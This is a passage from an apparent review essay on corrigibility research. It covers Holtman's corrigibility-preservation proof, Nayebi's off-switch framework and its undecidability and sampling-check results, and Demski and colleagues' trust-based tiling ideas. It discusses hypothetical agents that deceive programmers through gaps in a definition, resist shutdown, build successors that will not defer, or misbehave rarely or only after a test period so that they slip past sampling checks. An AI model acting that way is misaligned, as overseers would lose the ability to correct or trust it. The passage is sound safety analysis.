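They had also argued against penalties in general, including a penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons. An agent that would gain from deceiving its programmers, and loses points only for what they defined as deception, has an incentive to look for ways to deceive them that the definition doesn't cover. They compared adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Nayebi's agent gets points for true statements, but it could still mislead people by choosing which true statements to make. Nayebi relies on the low-impact score to prevent this when the result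 would be irreversible, so the protection depends on what the designers put on the list.

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Koen Holtman tries to prove that an agent will preserve its corrigibility. The paper adds a safety layer to an arbitrarily capable utility-maximiser that can reason about preserving its own utility function. Holtman proves that, in a large class of "non-hostile universes", the agent has an incentive to protect key elements of the layer. In a forum comment, *OK, so we now have n=2 people who read this*, Holtman says that the agent provably meets six requirements under stated conditions. Five of these are the full list from the 2015 paper, including the one about successors.

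This is closer to what Friendly AI researchers were looking for, because the proof includes the agent's reasons for keeping the layer. The main restriction is on the kind of world the proof covers. Holtman acknowledges that a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the safety features, and leaves open how to make an agent fail gracefully after a successful attack.

### Checking an agent that someone has altered

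If nothing guarantees that a successor will accept correction, people could try to inspect each new agent before approving it. Nayebi considers the hardest case, in which an attacker has already overwritten the agent's values, and proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility.

The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For any program P, one can build an agent that runs P step by step and misbehaves only if P stops. A procedure that could tell whether this agent will ever misbehave could also tell whether P stops, which is impossible. Like Gumbau Mezquita's theorem, this excludes only a method that works for every agent, and Nayebi mentions restricting the class of agents as one way to avoid the result.

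Nayebi prefers to check an agent's behaviour over a limited period. A checker can simulate the agent for a fixed number of steps, many times over, and estimate how often it misbehaves. Nayebi proposes this as a fast randomised test for agents that have no chance of misbehaving within that period. But the test in the proof passes any agent whose estimated failure rate is below one quarter. With enough runs, it would almost always pass an agent that misbehaves one time in ten. More runs and a stricter threshold would catch that agent, but sampling can't distinguish an agent that never misbehaves from one that does so extremely rarely. An agent that misbehaves only after the simulated period would also pass.

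Nayebi's claims have become more modest. In the 2025 version, Nayebi describes the framework as the first implementable one and suggests how to compute each score for a language model, for example by measuring deference as the probability that the model stops when told to. In the 2026 version, Nayebi calls it the first complete formal solution in the off-switch game and adds that it is not a turnkey solution for current language models.

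### Correction as a form of trust

Demski and colleagues suggest a way to treat successors and human correction with the same mathematics. They say one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Tiling theorems are about an agent trusting its later self. An AI that trusts a human in this sense does not want to prevent, encourage or otherwise manipulate the human's decisions, including a decision to switch it off.

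A theorem of this kind would help show that successors will also accept correction. If an AI expects to gain nothing by interfering with people, it also expects to gain nothing by building a successor that interferes on its behalf, provided the successor would be no more useful in other ways. The AI's reason for deferring would then also be a reason not to build machines that don't defer. Nayebi's deference points don't give the AI a reason to avoid building such machines.

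The difficulty lies in the assumptions, because the existing theorem for agents that choose one action at a time requires the agent to have strong faith in its later self's choices. For an AI judging a human, the counterpart would be something like assuming that the human is perfectly rational, as in the off-switch game. With a fallible human, the problem of fully updated deference would return. Nayebi's agent avoids that problem because its points for waiting don't depend on whether the human is right. Demski and colleagues present trust in humans as a future application of tiling theorems, but say the theorems need much more work before they yield significant practical advice on it.
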